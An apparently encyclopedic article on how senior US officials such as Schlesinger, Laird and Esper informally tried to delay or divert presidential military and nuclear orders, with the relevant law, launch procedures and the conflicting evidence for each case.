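# Informal Screening of Presidential Military Orders by Senior US Officials

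## How a presidential order reaches the forces and who may lawfully stop it

The president of the United States commands the armed forces, and no official below him has a general power to veto his military orders. But senior officials who distrusted a president have several times tried to slow his orders or keep him from giving them, though no rule required them to. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, reportedly did this in 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing. Mark Esper, who held the same office under Donald Trump, did it in June 2020. General Mark Milley, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was the country's most senior officer, did it in the last months of Trump's first term.

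Informal screening means an official's attempt to check, delay, divert or forestall a president's order when no rule assigns the official that role. It differs from advice, resignation and the refusal of an unlawful order. A general who tells the president that a strike is a mistake, and then passes the order on, has only given advice. An official who resigns leaves the order for a successor to carry out. An officer who refuses an unlawful order is doing what the law requires. These distinctions are harder to draw in practice. A commander who asks for more time because he has a real legal doubt is doing his job, while one who asks for the same time because he thinks the president is drunk is screening, and the two look the same to an observer.

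Informal screening depends on someone having to relay or carry out the president's order before a weapon is used. The people in that position and their legal powers differ between conventional and nuclear orders.

### Conventional orders

Under section 162 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the chain of command (the line of legal authority for giving orders) runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command, who then directs the units under that command. Combatant commands, such as Central Command, are the joint headquarters that conduct operations, each led by a four-star general or admiral. The Army and the other military departments are outside this chain. They train and equip forces and hand them over to the combatant commands, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.

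Section 162 opens with "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so the secretary's place in the chain of command is a default. A president who suspects his secretary of delaying an order can lawfully deal directly with the combatant commander.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is not in the chain of command, though he is often in the chain of communication, the route by which orders travel. Section 151 makes him the principal military adviser to the president, the secretary and the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defense policy. Under section 163, the president may communicate with the combatant commanders through the chairman, and the secretary may ask the chairman to oversee their activities, but this oversight explicitly confers no command authority.

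For *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, Jon Greenberg and Louis Jacobson (2021) of the fact-checking site PolitiFact asked scholars of civil-military relations about the chairman's role. James Joyner of Marine Corps University said that orders ordinarily pass through the chairman, but that no law requires this and he has no authority to countermand them. Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College added that nothing stops a president from calling the commander directly, even with a nuclear order. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, thought an order that skipped the chairman should still "raise red flags" and make its recipients investigate. The chairman's power therefore comes from habit, because he ordinarily sees orders as they are passed along and others would notice if he were left out.

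### Nuclear orders

Nuclear weapons have been subject to a separate rule since Harry Truman's presidency. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Truman told the military not to use another atomic bomb without his explicit approval, and in 1948 his National Security Council reserved the decision to the president. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) traces today's "sole authority" to those steps. The planners who built the present launch protocol in the early 1960s worried more about rogue officers than about a rogue president, according to an interview with the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair that Greenberg and Jacobson cite.

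In outline, a president initiating a launch would first confer with his advisers, if he chose to, and pick an option from a book of prepared attack plans. A military aide keeps the book near him in a satchel called the "football". The president would then contact the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, where an officer would challenge him to prove his identity. He would answer with codes from a small laminated card called the "biscuit", and the war room's staff would turn his choice into a launch order and transmit it.

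Bruce Blair, a missile launch officer in the 1970s, gives the fullest public account of the later steps in *Loose cannons* (2020). The order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen option, the time of launch, and the codes that unlock the weapons and prove the message genuine. Crews in silos, submarines and bombers compare those codes with their own, unlock the weapons and fire. In Blair's timeline for a response to a Russian missile attack, satellites detect the launch within a minute and the president hears of it between the fourth and ninth minutes. He has until about the seventeenth minute to decide. The order goes out by the twentieth, and two minutes later land-based missiles start to leave their silos, after which no one can recall them.

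Published accounts disagree about who stands between the president and the war room. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, said in written testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that the statutory chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander of Strategic Command, the combatant command responsible for long-range nuclear forces. General Mark Milley, in *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, wrote that the procedures require a decision conference, a call with the secretary, the chairman and legal counsel to authenticate the order and discuss its legality. In Blair's account, by contrast, the secretary has no formal part in authorizing or confirming an order, the war room sends it straight to the crews, and advisers who reach the call in time only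 listen unless the president asks for their views. He supposed that the "unless otherwise directed" clause in section 162 explains how the protocol can leave the secretary out.

The governing documents are classified, so outsiders cannot settle this. McKeon and Milley had official access that Blair lacked by then, but McKeon was restating the statute, and Milley was answering criticism of his own conduct and had reason to stress the chairman's part. Blair relied on long acquaintance with senior nuclear commanders and was arguing for changing the system. None of the three gives the secretary or the chairman a veto, and they disagree mainly over whether anyone senior is certain to hear the order before it leaves the Pentagon. If Blair is right, the only officer the president needs at that stage may be a brigadier general or a colonel on shift. Kos and Gibbons take a middle position, that the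 law does not oblige the president to consult anyone but in practice a conference would come first.

The president needs other people to carry out a nuclear launch order, but he does not need anyone's agreement to give it. An aide carries the satchel, an officer confirms his identity, and crews fire the weapons. He does not hold the codes that go into the launch order, which Blair says have always stayed in military custody. The military's two-person rule, which keeps any individual from launching a weapon alone, does not apply to him, and proposals to require a second approver have not become law.

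McKeon told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States needs congressional authorization to start a war against a nuclear-armed state, unless an attack is imminent. But according to Blair, most experts think the president can order a launch without it. The published procedure has no step for checking whether Congress has voted.

Feaver gave the senators a more reassuring account, which distinguished two cases. If the military wakes the president to report an incoming attack, he has minutes to decide, and the system would carry out his decision. But an angry president who woke the military himself would need many people to cooperate, and they would ask why. Blair doubted they would ask in time, since forces on alert can execute a prepared option within a few minutes. His own crew had rehearsed until they could launch scores of missiles one to two minutes after receiving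 an order. Feaver is surely right about the number of people involved, but most of them are in no position to object. A launch crew sees only a valid code and cannot tell what state of mind the president is in.

### The duty to obey and the duty to refuse

A member of the armed forces who disobeys a lawful order commits a crime under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the services. *Refusing Illegal Military Orders* (Riebling, 2025) points out that enlisted personnel swear to obey the president and their superiors, whereas officers swear to support the Constitution and discharge their duties, with no explicit promise of obedience. This difference does not entitle officers to choose which orders to obey. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook of the military courts, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates who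 disobey it do so at their own peril.

The inference that an order is lawful does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. The classic test comes from the case of Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley argued that he had followed orders, but in 1973 the Court of Military Appeals upheld his conviction, holding that orders are no excuse if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known they were unlawful. Such orders are called manifestly unlawful, and a service member must refuse them.

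The test of whether an order is obviously unlawful works well for orders to commit massacres. It helps much less when an order's legality depends on facts the subordinate lacks or on a question that divides lawyers. A soldier has a defense for obeying an order that was not obviously unlawful, even if it later proves so, but not for refusing an order that later proves lawful. The law therefore favors obedience in every doubtful case, which is what an army usually needs.

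A dispute from late 2025 shows how much doubt there can be about whether an order is lawful. Riebling writes that six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, urged service members in a video to refuse illegal orders. The video came amid American strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, which had killed 83 people since September. Democratic lawmakers said the strikes were illegal, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had written an opinion that they were lawful. An officer who had read that opinion would struggle to call a strike order manifestly unlawful, even if the opinion was wrong.

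### What General Kehler told the Senate

The most direct public discussion of refusing a nuclear order took place on 14 November 2017, at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's first hearing on the subject in 41 years. Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" that summer, and Senator Chris Murphy said openly that the committee was worried about an unstable president. The main military witness was retired General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013.

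In his prepared *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, Kehler (2017) wrote that the law of war governs nuclear weapons as it does any other weapon. An attack must serve a military necessity, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Service members must follow legal orders from a proper authority, and they are "equally bound to question (and ultimately refuse)" illegal ones. He held senior people, including himself when he was in command, responsible for checking that orders were legal, so that crews could trust that this had been done. He told the senators that when he was a missile officer, he had no means of knowing whether a target was legal.

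Senator Ben Cardin asked whether a commander could disobey a presidential order for a nuclear first strike that failed the test of proportionality. Kehler said yes, but conceded that reaching that conclusion would be very difficult. Senator Ron Johnson then asked what he would do with an order that had not gone through the proper process. Kehler said he would have raised a question and said he was "not ready to proceed". Asked what would happen next, he said he did not know exactly, since it had never happened.

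Other answers that morning weakened the assurance further. Senator Todd Young, a former Marine, asked what legal standard an officer should apply when judging necessity and proportionality. McKeon knew of no strict standard, and Kehler could not describe one offhand. McKeon also said that if a commander refused an order, the president could have the secretary order the commander to comply and, if that failed, replace either of them. He called this a constitutional crisis, but the president would have the power to do all of it.

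Kehler's written reply to a later question from Senator Cory Booker may matter most. Military lawyers review the prepared options in advance. If the president picks one of them, Kehler thought further legal discussion was appropriate where the actual situation was completely different from those the planners had considered. Much of the legal case for a prepared option is therefore settled before the president chooses it. Kehler's testimony is good evidence that a Strategic Command chief can regard refusal as part of his job. It is weaker evidence that a refusal would succeed, and he did not claim that it would.

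### Troops at home and an unfit president

Orders to use troops inside the United States fall under separate statutes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The ban does not cover National Guard units under a governor's command. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a set of statutes that lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. He may also send them without a request when he considers that rebellion or unlawful obstruction has made it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of constitutional rights that their state fails to protect. He must first issue a proclamation ordering those responsible to disperse. The president largely decides whether these conditions exist, and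 in 1827 the Supreme Court treated a president's finding under a similar militia law as conclusive. An officer ordered to police a city with active-duty soldiers therefore has a strong legal objection if the president has not invoked the Act, but loses most of that objection once the president invokes it, even if the emergency looks doubtful.

When the president himself is the problem, the formal remedy short of impeachment is Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, ratified in 1967. The vice president and a majority of the Cabinet may declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to discharge his duties. The vice president then immediately becomes acting president, with control of nuclear weapons. If the president contests the declaration, they have four days to repeat it, and Congress must then decide within 21 days. The president regains his powers unless two-thirds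 of both houses vote against him. No vice president had used the section by the end of 2025. It gives the secretary of defense no role beyond his single vote in the Cabinet, and it gives generals none. It also requires a vice president willing to act against the person who chose him and enough time to canvass the Cabinet, and both may be lacking if the president is already on the telephone to the war room.

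### Orders that are lawful in form

Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the 2017 hearing, asked Kehler whether he would treat an order as legal if it came in an unexpected call at a tense moment, without any discussion in the National Security Council. Kehler said he had never felt that he had to vet orders through the council. He said his obligations were to give advice, raise any concerns, and follow or refuse the order depending on whether it was legal. By his account, an order could be lawful even without any of the usual deliberation.

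An unprovoked, all-out nuclear attack would probably be unlawful because it could not be proportionate, and an officer who refused to carry it out would have the law of war behind him. The defense analyst John Pike said roughly this to Greenberg and Jacobson in 2021 about starting a global nuclear war. Some would extend the argument to every truly mad nuclear order, but it is weaker for smaller orders. A president might demand a strike with one low-yield weapon on a remote missile base during a crisis, a conventional raid likely to start a war, or the deployment of paratroopers in an American city after he has signed the proclamation. Each order could come from the right person by the right route, with a legal opinion attached, and still strike the secretary of defense who receives it as reckless, or as the act of a man no longer in command of himself. Military law has no category for such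 an order. The secretary may argue or resign, and the vice president may start on the 25th Amendment if he is willing and there is time. No rule covers anything else the secretary might do to stop the order.

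## Diverting orders to another official, as Schlesinger reportedly did in 1974

By the summer of 1974, Richard Nixon was close to losing the presidency. Congress was moving to impeach him over his part in covering up a 1972 burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex, which his reelection committee had organized. His aides worried about his drinking and his state of mind. Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, sometimes claimed that "if the President had his way, we'd have a nuclear war every week", according to TIME's *WATERGATE*. Kissinger also had aides tape his telephone calls with Nixon or listen in on them.

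Nixon had partly invited such fears. He believed in the "madman theory", the idea that adversaries would give way if they thought him capable of using nuclear weapons. TIME recounts a story that he alarmed Schlesinger and other advisers by saying that one telephone call from his office could leave 70 million people dead in 25 minutes. Senator Alan Cranston of California reportedly warned Schlesinger of "the need for keeping a berserk President from plunging us into a holocaust".

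Joseph Laitin, a spokesman at the Office of Management and Budget, put the problem to Schlesinger more precisely that spring. In an account quoted by Blaine Taylor in an article for the Warfare History Network, Laitin said he was prompted by an encounter in the White House basement. Nixon, wild-eyed, came running down the stairs, knocked him off balance and ran on, followed by six Secret Service agents. Laitin went back to his office, called Schlesinger on a private line and asked whether Nixon could order the use of atomic weapons without going through the secretary of defense. He added that in Schlesinger's place he would want to know which combat-ready troops were near enough to surround the White House if Nixon asked them to. Schlesinger hung up after Laitin said he would also want to know which other unit could overcome those troops and would obey only the chain of command.

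Laitin had raised two separate dangers, a nuclear order and a troop movement in Washington. Much of the disagreement about what Schlesinger did arises because later writers often confuse the two.

### What Schlesinger asked for

About two weeks before Nixon resigned on 9 August, Schlesinger called in General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Seymour Hersh described the meeting in "The Pardon" (*The Atlantic Monthly*, August 1983), which UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983) summarized. According to Hersh, Schlesinger asked Brown in conversation for a commitment that neither he nor the other chiefs would respond to a White House order to use military force without telling Schlesinger immediately. Brown relayed the request to the other chiefs.

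Schlesinger himself later described a firmer instruction. The Department of Defense's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of its official history, quotes his recollection that any White House order "that came in other than through me" was to go directly to him "and not to be acted upon". If the chiefs only had to inform the secretary, they could still carry out the order, but if they had to wait for him, he had a veto, at least until the president found a way around it.

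Roughly, the arrangement meant that if Nixon, or an aide using his name, telephoned a general and told him to send a battalion to the capital, the general would keep his troops where they were and report the call, because such orders normally came from the Pentagon. Brown said that troop orders had to go through a Pentagon command center, so he would receive an unusual one within two minutes and be in the secretary's office 30 seconds later. Schlesinger could then pass the order on, take it up with Nixon or refuse to let it through.

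Schlesinger also prepared for a commander who obeyed without calling. The Marines were by far the strongest force near Washington, and he distrusted their commandant, General Robert Cushman. Cushman had worked for Nixon in the 1950s and later, as deputy director of the CIA, had ordered the agency to support illegal operations involving the White House "plumbers". Schlesinger therefore found out how quickly the Army's 82nd Airborne Division could reach the capital from Fort Bragg in North Carolina. He dreaded having to use it, because a confrontation between the Army and Marines at the White House "would've been a bloody mess". Cushman also sat with the Joint Chiefs, so Brown presumably relayed Schlesinger's request to him too.

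How far this departed from the rules depends on who would have given the order. A White House aide has no authority to command troops, so a general who checks an aide's call with the secretary of defense is only making sure that the order is real. But if Nixon himself had called and made clear that he meant to bypass Schlesinger, a general who held the order until Schlesinger approved it would have been taking part in informal screening. Schlesinger always defended himself by saying that he had protected the integrity of the chain of command. That is a good defense for stopping a meddling aide, but a weaker one for stopping the president, who was at the top of that chain.

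### The evidence for the meeting with Brown

The story became public on 22 August 1974, two weeks after Nixon left office, when the *Washington Post* reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had watched closely to make sure no orders reached military units outside the normal chain of command. The *New York Times* followed on its front page three days later. A senior Pentagon official told the paper that Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact units directly and have them block the "constitutional process", though the official also called the concern hypothetical. On the record, Schlesinger said only that he had assured himself there would be "no question about the proper constitutional and legislated chain of command". The historian Gil Troy, in The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, calls this a "non-denial denial".

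These reports are more credible for being the closest in time to the events, but they are not independent of Schlesinger. Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon, was stunned to learn that his secretary of defense had started them with remarks at a press luncheon. Ford later wrote that to suggest that commanders might join in illegal action was "to stab our armed forces in the back", and he called Schlesinger's behavior "inexcusable". Ford's anger is good evidence that Schlesinger made the claim, but not that it was true. Brown told Ford that there had been no alert and that headquarters had no recorded messages from Schlesinger's office. If Brown was accurate, that rules out a written order from Schlesinger but not a private conversation, and Troy thinks Brown chose his words with that in mind.

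Hersh's article, published nine years later, quoted one of the chiefs who heard Brown's news. The chief, whom Hersh did not name, recalled, "We sat around looking at our fingernails; we didn't want to look at each ..." He said that if the chiefs agreed on anything, it was that "Schlesinger was coming unglued". Troy concedes that Hersh's reporting is not always reliable. But this chief had no obvious reason to invent a story that later made Schlesinger a hero, since he thought the secretary was losing his grip.

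Admiral James Holloway, who had just taken over as head of the Navy, told much the same story under his own name. In the account that Taylor quotes, Brown's hands were shaking as he read from his notes of the meeting. But Holloway remembered Schlesinger asking for an agreement that none of the chiefs would carry out any order unless all of them agreed to it, which would in effect have given a veto to each chief rather than to the secretary. Brown's notes might show which version is right, but nobody has published them.

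Schlesinger's conversation with Brown very probably took place. Holloway and Hersh's unnamed chief both described Brown's report of the meeting, and Brown said afterwards that the secretary "had a responsibility to raise these sort of matters". The best-known skeptic, the Watergate historian Stanley Kutler, argued in History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* that the whole story came from Schlesinger and that neither documents nor other officials supported it, but he was wrong about the officials.

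Kutler had better grounds for doubting that there was anything to guard against. He found no sign, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, that Nixon or his staff had considered using troops to stay in office, and he thought Nixon was too broken by August to try. Two recollections suggest otherwise. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, Holloway's predecessor, told Schlesinger that Nixon had sounded out the Joint Chiefs the previous Christmas about whether he could count on military support in a crisis. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that on 2 August Alexander Haig, the general who served as White House chief of staff, told him it might be necessary to put the 82nd Airborne around the White House to protect the president. Kissinger called this nonsense, and Haig agreed, saying he only wanted Kissinger to know what kind of ideas people were discussing.

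Neither recollection shows that Nixon had a plan. Zumwalt's story comes secondhand from Schlesinger. Haig may have been floating the idea for Nixon, warning Kissinger about it, or trying to seem important. He later hinted that he had helped secure a peaceful transfer of power, and at other times hinted at dangers he would not describe. If Kissinger's account is right, though, someone in the White House was thinking about the same division that Schlesinger was counting on to oppose the Marines.

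Pentagon historians nonetheless accept the story. *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, another chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, describes a scheme under which Schlesinger would have "vetted and potentially canceled" orders from Nixon or the White House. It also credits him with ensuring that Nixon gave the military no improper orders. That claim is too strong, because nobody has shown that Nixon was about to give any.

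### Nuclear orders, Kissinger and the missing paper

The best-known version of the story is now about nuclear weapons, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the meeting with Brown. William Broad and David Sanger of the *New York Times* wrote in 2016 that Schlesinger had told the military to divert any emergency orders, especially nuclear ones, to himself or Kissinger. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* quotes the passage, in which they call the instruction "completely extralegal" and "perhaps mutinous". Blair named the same two men in 2020 and described the instruction as covering nuclear orders that came "out of the blue". The story has served as a precedent, which General Milley reportedly had in mind in January 2021, so it matters whether the nuclear part is true.

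As Taylor and UPI quote them, Schlesinger and the chiefs did not describe Kissinger as part of the arrangement or single out nuclear weapons. Schlesinger spoke of "every order" from the White House, which would include a nuclear one, but the contingency he discussed in detail was Marines on the White House lawn.

Kissinger would also have been an odd partner for Schlesinger. The two men had been feuding for a year, and in June 1974 Schlesinger ordered his subordinates to accept no guidance "under the sun" from the State Department on any subject. Giving the head of that department a say over military orders a few weeks later would have been a sharp reversal. It is not impossible, since a second official would have been useful if Nixon had dismissed Schlesinger or if nobody could find him. But the claim needs a witness to support it, and for decades there was none.

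The journalist Garrett Graff believed he had found a witness to Schlesinger's order. In *Watergate: A New History*, excerpted in Axios' *First look* (2022), he writes that Schlesinger sent word to military leaders to check any nuclear launch order with him or Kissinger before executing it. The witness, who would speak only anonymously, served in a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria in August 1974 and remembered seeing the order. But his paraphrase does not match Graff's summary. As he remembered it, the message came under Schlesinger's name and forbade the deployment of troops unless Kissinger had co-signed the order. It did not mention a nuclear launch or tell anyone to call Schlesinger. The soldier may have garbled a real message after almost fifty years, but his testimony as it stands supports a different instruction from the one Graff describes.

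Blair also placed Schlesinger's instruction before the worldwide alert of October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Brown was not yet chairman. Every other account puts it in the last weeks of Nixon's presidency. Schlesinger may have given two instructions, but Blair, who was a junior missile officer at the time and learned of the matter later, more likely had the sequence wrong.

Kutler did find some written messages. On 8 August, the day before the resignation, Brown advised commanders in the United States and abroad to be more vigilant. He also urged them not to be eager to implement the order, and Kutler could not tell what that meant. The next day two messages went out under Schlesinger's name, one passing on Ford's thanks to the armed forces and the other pledging their loyalty to him. Kutler thought both were boilerplate. The soldier in Bavaria may have remembered a local version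 of Brown's message, but no one has produced a text that shows this.

Those who believe the story reply that nobody would have put such an instruction in writing. Troy finds it easier to believe that Schlesinger risked his career to protect the country than that he risked his reputation by inventing the story. Caution could explain the lack of a record of the talk with Brown, but it conflicts with Graff's evidence. If the soldier who recalled reading the instruction in Bavaria is right, Schlesinger put his name to it and had it sent as far as Germany, so believers can't rely on the soldier's account while also arguing that Schlesinger was too careful to leave a record.

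### Where the check could have failed

Nobody knows whether the arrangement would have worked, because Nixon never gave an order that tested it. It depended first on officers who had little faith in Schlesinger, the man who asked for it. Chiefs who thought he was becoming unstable might have responded to a strange order by asking Nixon about Schlesinger, instead of checking the order with Schlesinger. Holloway thought no arrangement was needed. He said five chiefs with an average of 40 years' experience would have found a way to do the right thing, but he did not say what that was.

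Commanders elsewhere took offense even at Schlesinger's bland message of loyalty. Admiral Thomas Moorer, Brown's predecessor as chairman, called it "ridiculous", since no officer could act outside the chain of command. General Bruce Palmer, who headed the Readiness Command in Florida, found it "insulting to our uniformed men and women". Officers who felt this strongly about civilian control would probably have questioned a call from Haig without any prompting. Brown's legal aide told Kutler as much, adding that many commanders despised Haig. It is harder to say how they would have responded to a call from Nixon, because they had spent their careers learning to obey civilian authority and he was its highest holder.

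Nixon could also have removed Schlesinger. Taylor believes that Nixon would have done so, that the chiefs would then have acquiesced, and that the troops would have reached Washington. He doubts that the troops would have fired on a crowd there, only four years after National Guardsmen shot students at Kent State University. Taylor admits that this is speculation, but any plan that relies on one official is vulnerable if the president can dismiss that official.

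The instruction would have been even weaker against a nuclear order. Brown's two minutes applied to troop movements, which take hours or days to carry out. If Blair is right that a launch order bypasses the secretary, the check could have worked only if the duty officer in the Pentagon war room had held back an authenticated presidential order while telephoning Schlesinger. Nobody has publicly said that such an officer ever received that instruction. Blair thought that senior officials were poorly placed to improvise a way to stop a launch.

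Blair's own experience suggests how little the crews would have known. On the night of the October 1973 alert, he was in an underground launch center in Montana when an emergency message ordered him and his crewmate to get ready to fire. They took the launch keys and codes from their safe, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited for the order. According to Blair, Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence", and Kissinger, Schlesinger, Haig and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had raised the alert without him. The crew knew nothing of this, or of any instruction about checking the president's orders. Officials who bypass a president may also make nuclear weapons readier to fire, as they did that night with thousands of them.

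The arrangement also put great trust in Schlesinger's judgment. In May 1975, when Cambodia's Khmer Rouge seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Ford ordered four bombing runs. Schlesinger thought using B-52 bombers would be overkill. According to Kissinger's memoirs, the first wave dropped no bombs, although Schlesinger told Ford that the strike had been "completed", and the fourth never took place. Ford came to believe that Schlesinger had deliberately ignored his orders, and dismissed him that November after further quarrels. Kissinger was hostile to Schlesinger, and confusion in a fast-moving crisis may explain some of this. But if Ford's suspicion was right, Schlesinger used the kind of obstruction he had prepared for a desperate president against one whom few people thought unbalanced, because they disagreed about tactics. Whether any official should have that power is a separate question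 from whether the method works.

### Laird's delay over the 1969 alert

In October 1969, Nixon told his first secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, to put American nuclear forces on high alert. Broad and Sanger, drawing on the work of Stanford nuclear scholar Scott Sagan, write that Laird tried to ignore the order, making excuses about exercises and readiness in the hope that Nixon would forget about it. Nixon persisted, and the alert went ahead. Sagan found that a B-52 carrying thermonuclear weapons came dangerously close to an accident during the operation.

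The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* uses declassified documents to describe the alert. General Earle Wheeler, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, directed commanders around the world to take steps that the Soviet Union would notice but not find threatening in themselves. He suggested grounding combat aircraft in some areas for readiness checks, imposing periods of radio silence and watching Soviet ships more closely. He told the commanders only that "higher authority" had directed these steps. Moscow showed no concern and may not have noticed the alert.

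Wheeler could not have told them much more. On 6 November, after the test had ended, he wrote to Laird that he could hardly judge its success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not explain the alert either. Nixon may have wanted to frighten Moscow into putting pressure on North Vietnam, as Broad and Sanger assume, or to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, whose border dispute with the Soviet Union was escalating.

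Laird's delays required no accomplices and no instruction that might leak. He could also deny that he was stalling, because scheduling problems were a plausible excuse. But delay only works if the president drops the idea. Schlesinger's arrangement was meant for a president who would persist and would go to someone else if his secretary stalled, so it needed the chiefs' help.

The 1969 alert also weakens Peter Feaver's 2017 assurance to the Senate that officers would ask an angry president why he wanted to use nuclear weapons. It is the only time Nixon is known to have pressed an unexplained nuclear order on a reluctant secretary, and commanders carried it out without knowing what it was for. The chairman did ask the secretary about its purpose, but in a letter after the forces had stood down. Officers might well have balked at an order to launch, which is far graver than an order to ground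 aircraft and keep radio silence.

### Major Hering's question

The officers with the launch keys were the last people who might stop a launch order if senior officials could not. Major Harold Hering, a decorated Air Force helicopter pilot who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to become one of these officers in late 1973 at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. During a class, he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president".

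His instructors could show him how to check an order's code against one kept in a sealed envelope, but a match could not answer his question or show whether anyone had been in a position to object.

The Air Force removed Hering from training. When he got no satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed to a board of inquiry, where the Air Force argued that a launch officer had no "need to know" whether a launch order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He said an officer turning the key could not tell whether he was keeping his oath.

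General Russell Dougherty, who led the Strategic Air Command in the mid-1970s, later claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the keys. Hering denied this and maintained that he had consistently said he would follow orders, though with a troubled conscience if no one would explain the checks on the president, which he assumed must exist. The dispute affects how one judges the Air Force, because a nuclear force cannot easily keep a crewman who reserves the right not to fire. Deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that crews will fire. But if Hering was telling the truth, the Air Force dismissed him for wanting to know who else had looked at the order, even though he would have fired.

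Schlesinger was secretary of defense throughout Hering's case. In the summer of 1974, while the case was still unresolved, he shared his own doubts about the president's orders with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The board ruled against Hering in January 1975, and after his discharge he found work as a long-haul truck driver.

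## Opposing an order before it is given, as Esper did in 2020

On the morning of 1 June 2020, Mark Esper thought Donald Trump was about to order paratroopers into the streets of Washington. He spent the next few days trying to keep Trump from giving the order. Unlike Schlesinger in 1974, he made no arrangement to intercept it.

The crisis had begun a week earlier, when a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Most of the protests that followed were peaceful, but some turned into riots. That July, General Mark Milley told a House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Department of Defense Authorities and Roles Related to Civilian Law Enforcement* (2021), that there was violence in 34 major cities by 31 May. He said Washington had just had three nights of it, with more than 420 arrests and 150 injured law enforcement officers, and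 that officials had told him it was the worst the city had seen in over 30 years.

### The events of 1 to 6 June

Trump met his advisers in the Oval Office on Monday morning. Esper described the meeting in his memoir, *A Sacred Oath* (2022), and on *60 Minutes* (CBS News, *Former defense secretary Mark Esper*). By his account, Trump swore at everyone in the room, called them losers, and was about to send 10,000 active-duty troops into the capital. Then he asked about the protesters: "Can't you just shoot them? Just shoot them in the legs or something." Esper, Milley and Attorney General William Barr objected to the troop demand, according to CBS News, and Trump did not give the order.

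That day Esper and Milley urged state governors to activate their National Guard. On a call with them, Esper spoke of the need to "dominate the battlespace". By the afternoon the Pentagon expected to have 1,200 members of the District of Columbia's Guard on duty that night. It estimated it needed 3,800 more and began asking other states for them.

In a Rose Garden speech that evening, quoted in Defense One's *Esper Opposes Insurrection Act Use*, Trump said that if a city or state would not protect its residents, he would "deploy the United States military and quickly solve the problem for them". Meanwhile the Park Police used force to drive protesters out of Lafayette Square, the park in front of the White House. Esper and Milley were on their way to an FBI command post when the White House called them back to update the president. Instead they ended up walking across the park with him to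 St. John's Episcopal Church, which rioters had set on fire. Trump held up a Bible for the cameras, and Esper joined him when told to.

Esper later testified that the Guard had stood behind the police in the park and had not advanced on the crowd, fired rubber bullets or used chemical agents. More than five weeks after the event, neither he nor Milley could tell the committee who had given the order to clear the square. The committee's chairman, Adam Smith, said he found that hard to believe.

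On Tuesday, 2 June, the Pentagon began staging about 1,700 active-duty troops at bases outside the city. They included 750 soldiers of the 82nd Airborne Division, according to McLaughlin, Martinez and Seyler (2020) of ABC News, as well as military police from Fort Bragg and from Fort Drum in New York. Schlesinger had counted on the same division in 1974.

On Wednesday morning, Esper told reporters that active-duty troops should enforce the law only as a last resort and in the most dire situations. "We are not in one of those situations now," he said. "I do not support invoking the Insurrection Act." Just after 10 a.m., Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy received a Pentagon order to send about 200 of the paratroopers home. Esper went from the press conference to the White House, and hours later the Pentagon told McCarthy that Esper had overturned the order. *Esper reverses plan to send active-duty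 troops home, says army secretary* (Baldor, 2020) attributes this sequence to McCarthy, who said the paratroopers would stay another 24 hours. A Pentagon spokesman told ABC News that there was "no change".

The troops began to leave on Thursday, 4 June, and by Saturday all were back at their home stations. None had entered the District, and Trump had not invoked the Insurrection Act.

### Conflicting accounts of the Oval Office meeting

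Everyone agrees that the advisers discussed active-duty troops on Monday morning and that some troops then moved to bases near the capital. The dispute is over whether anyone had to talk Trump out of sending them into the city.

CBS News reported the demand for 10,000 troops within the week, in *Trump demanded 10,000 active-duty troops deploy to streets*, citing an unnamed senior administration official. The report is valuable because it appeared almost two years before Esper's memoir, when he had no book to promote. But the official may have been Esper or someone close to him, in which case the report and the memoir both rest on his account.

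Barr, who had been at the meeting, called the story "completely false" on 7 June, in CBS News' *Transcript* (2020). He said Trump had never suggested that regular troops were needed "at that point", and that the plan was only to keep some on standby. BloombergQuint's *Barr Denies Trump Demanded 10,000 Troops to Quell Protests* reports that Barr thought he, Esper and Milley had all agreed. It adds that CBS stood by its report.

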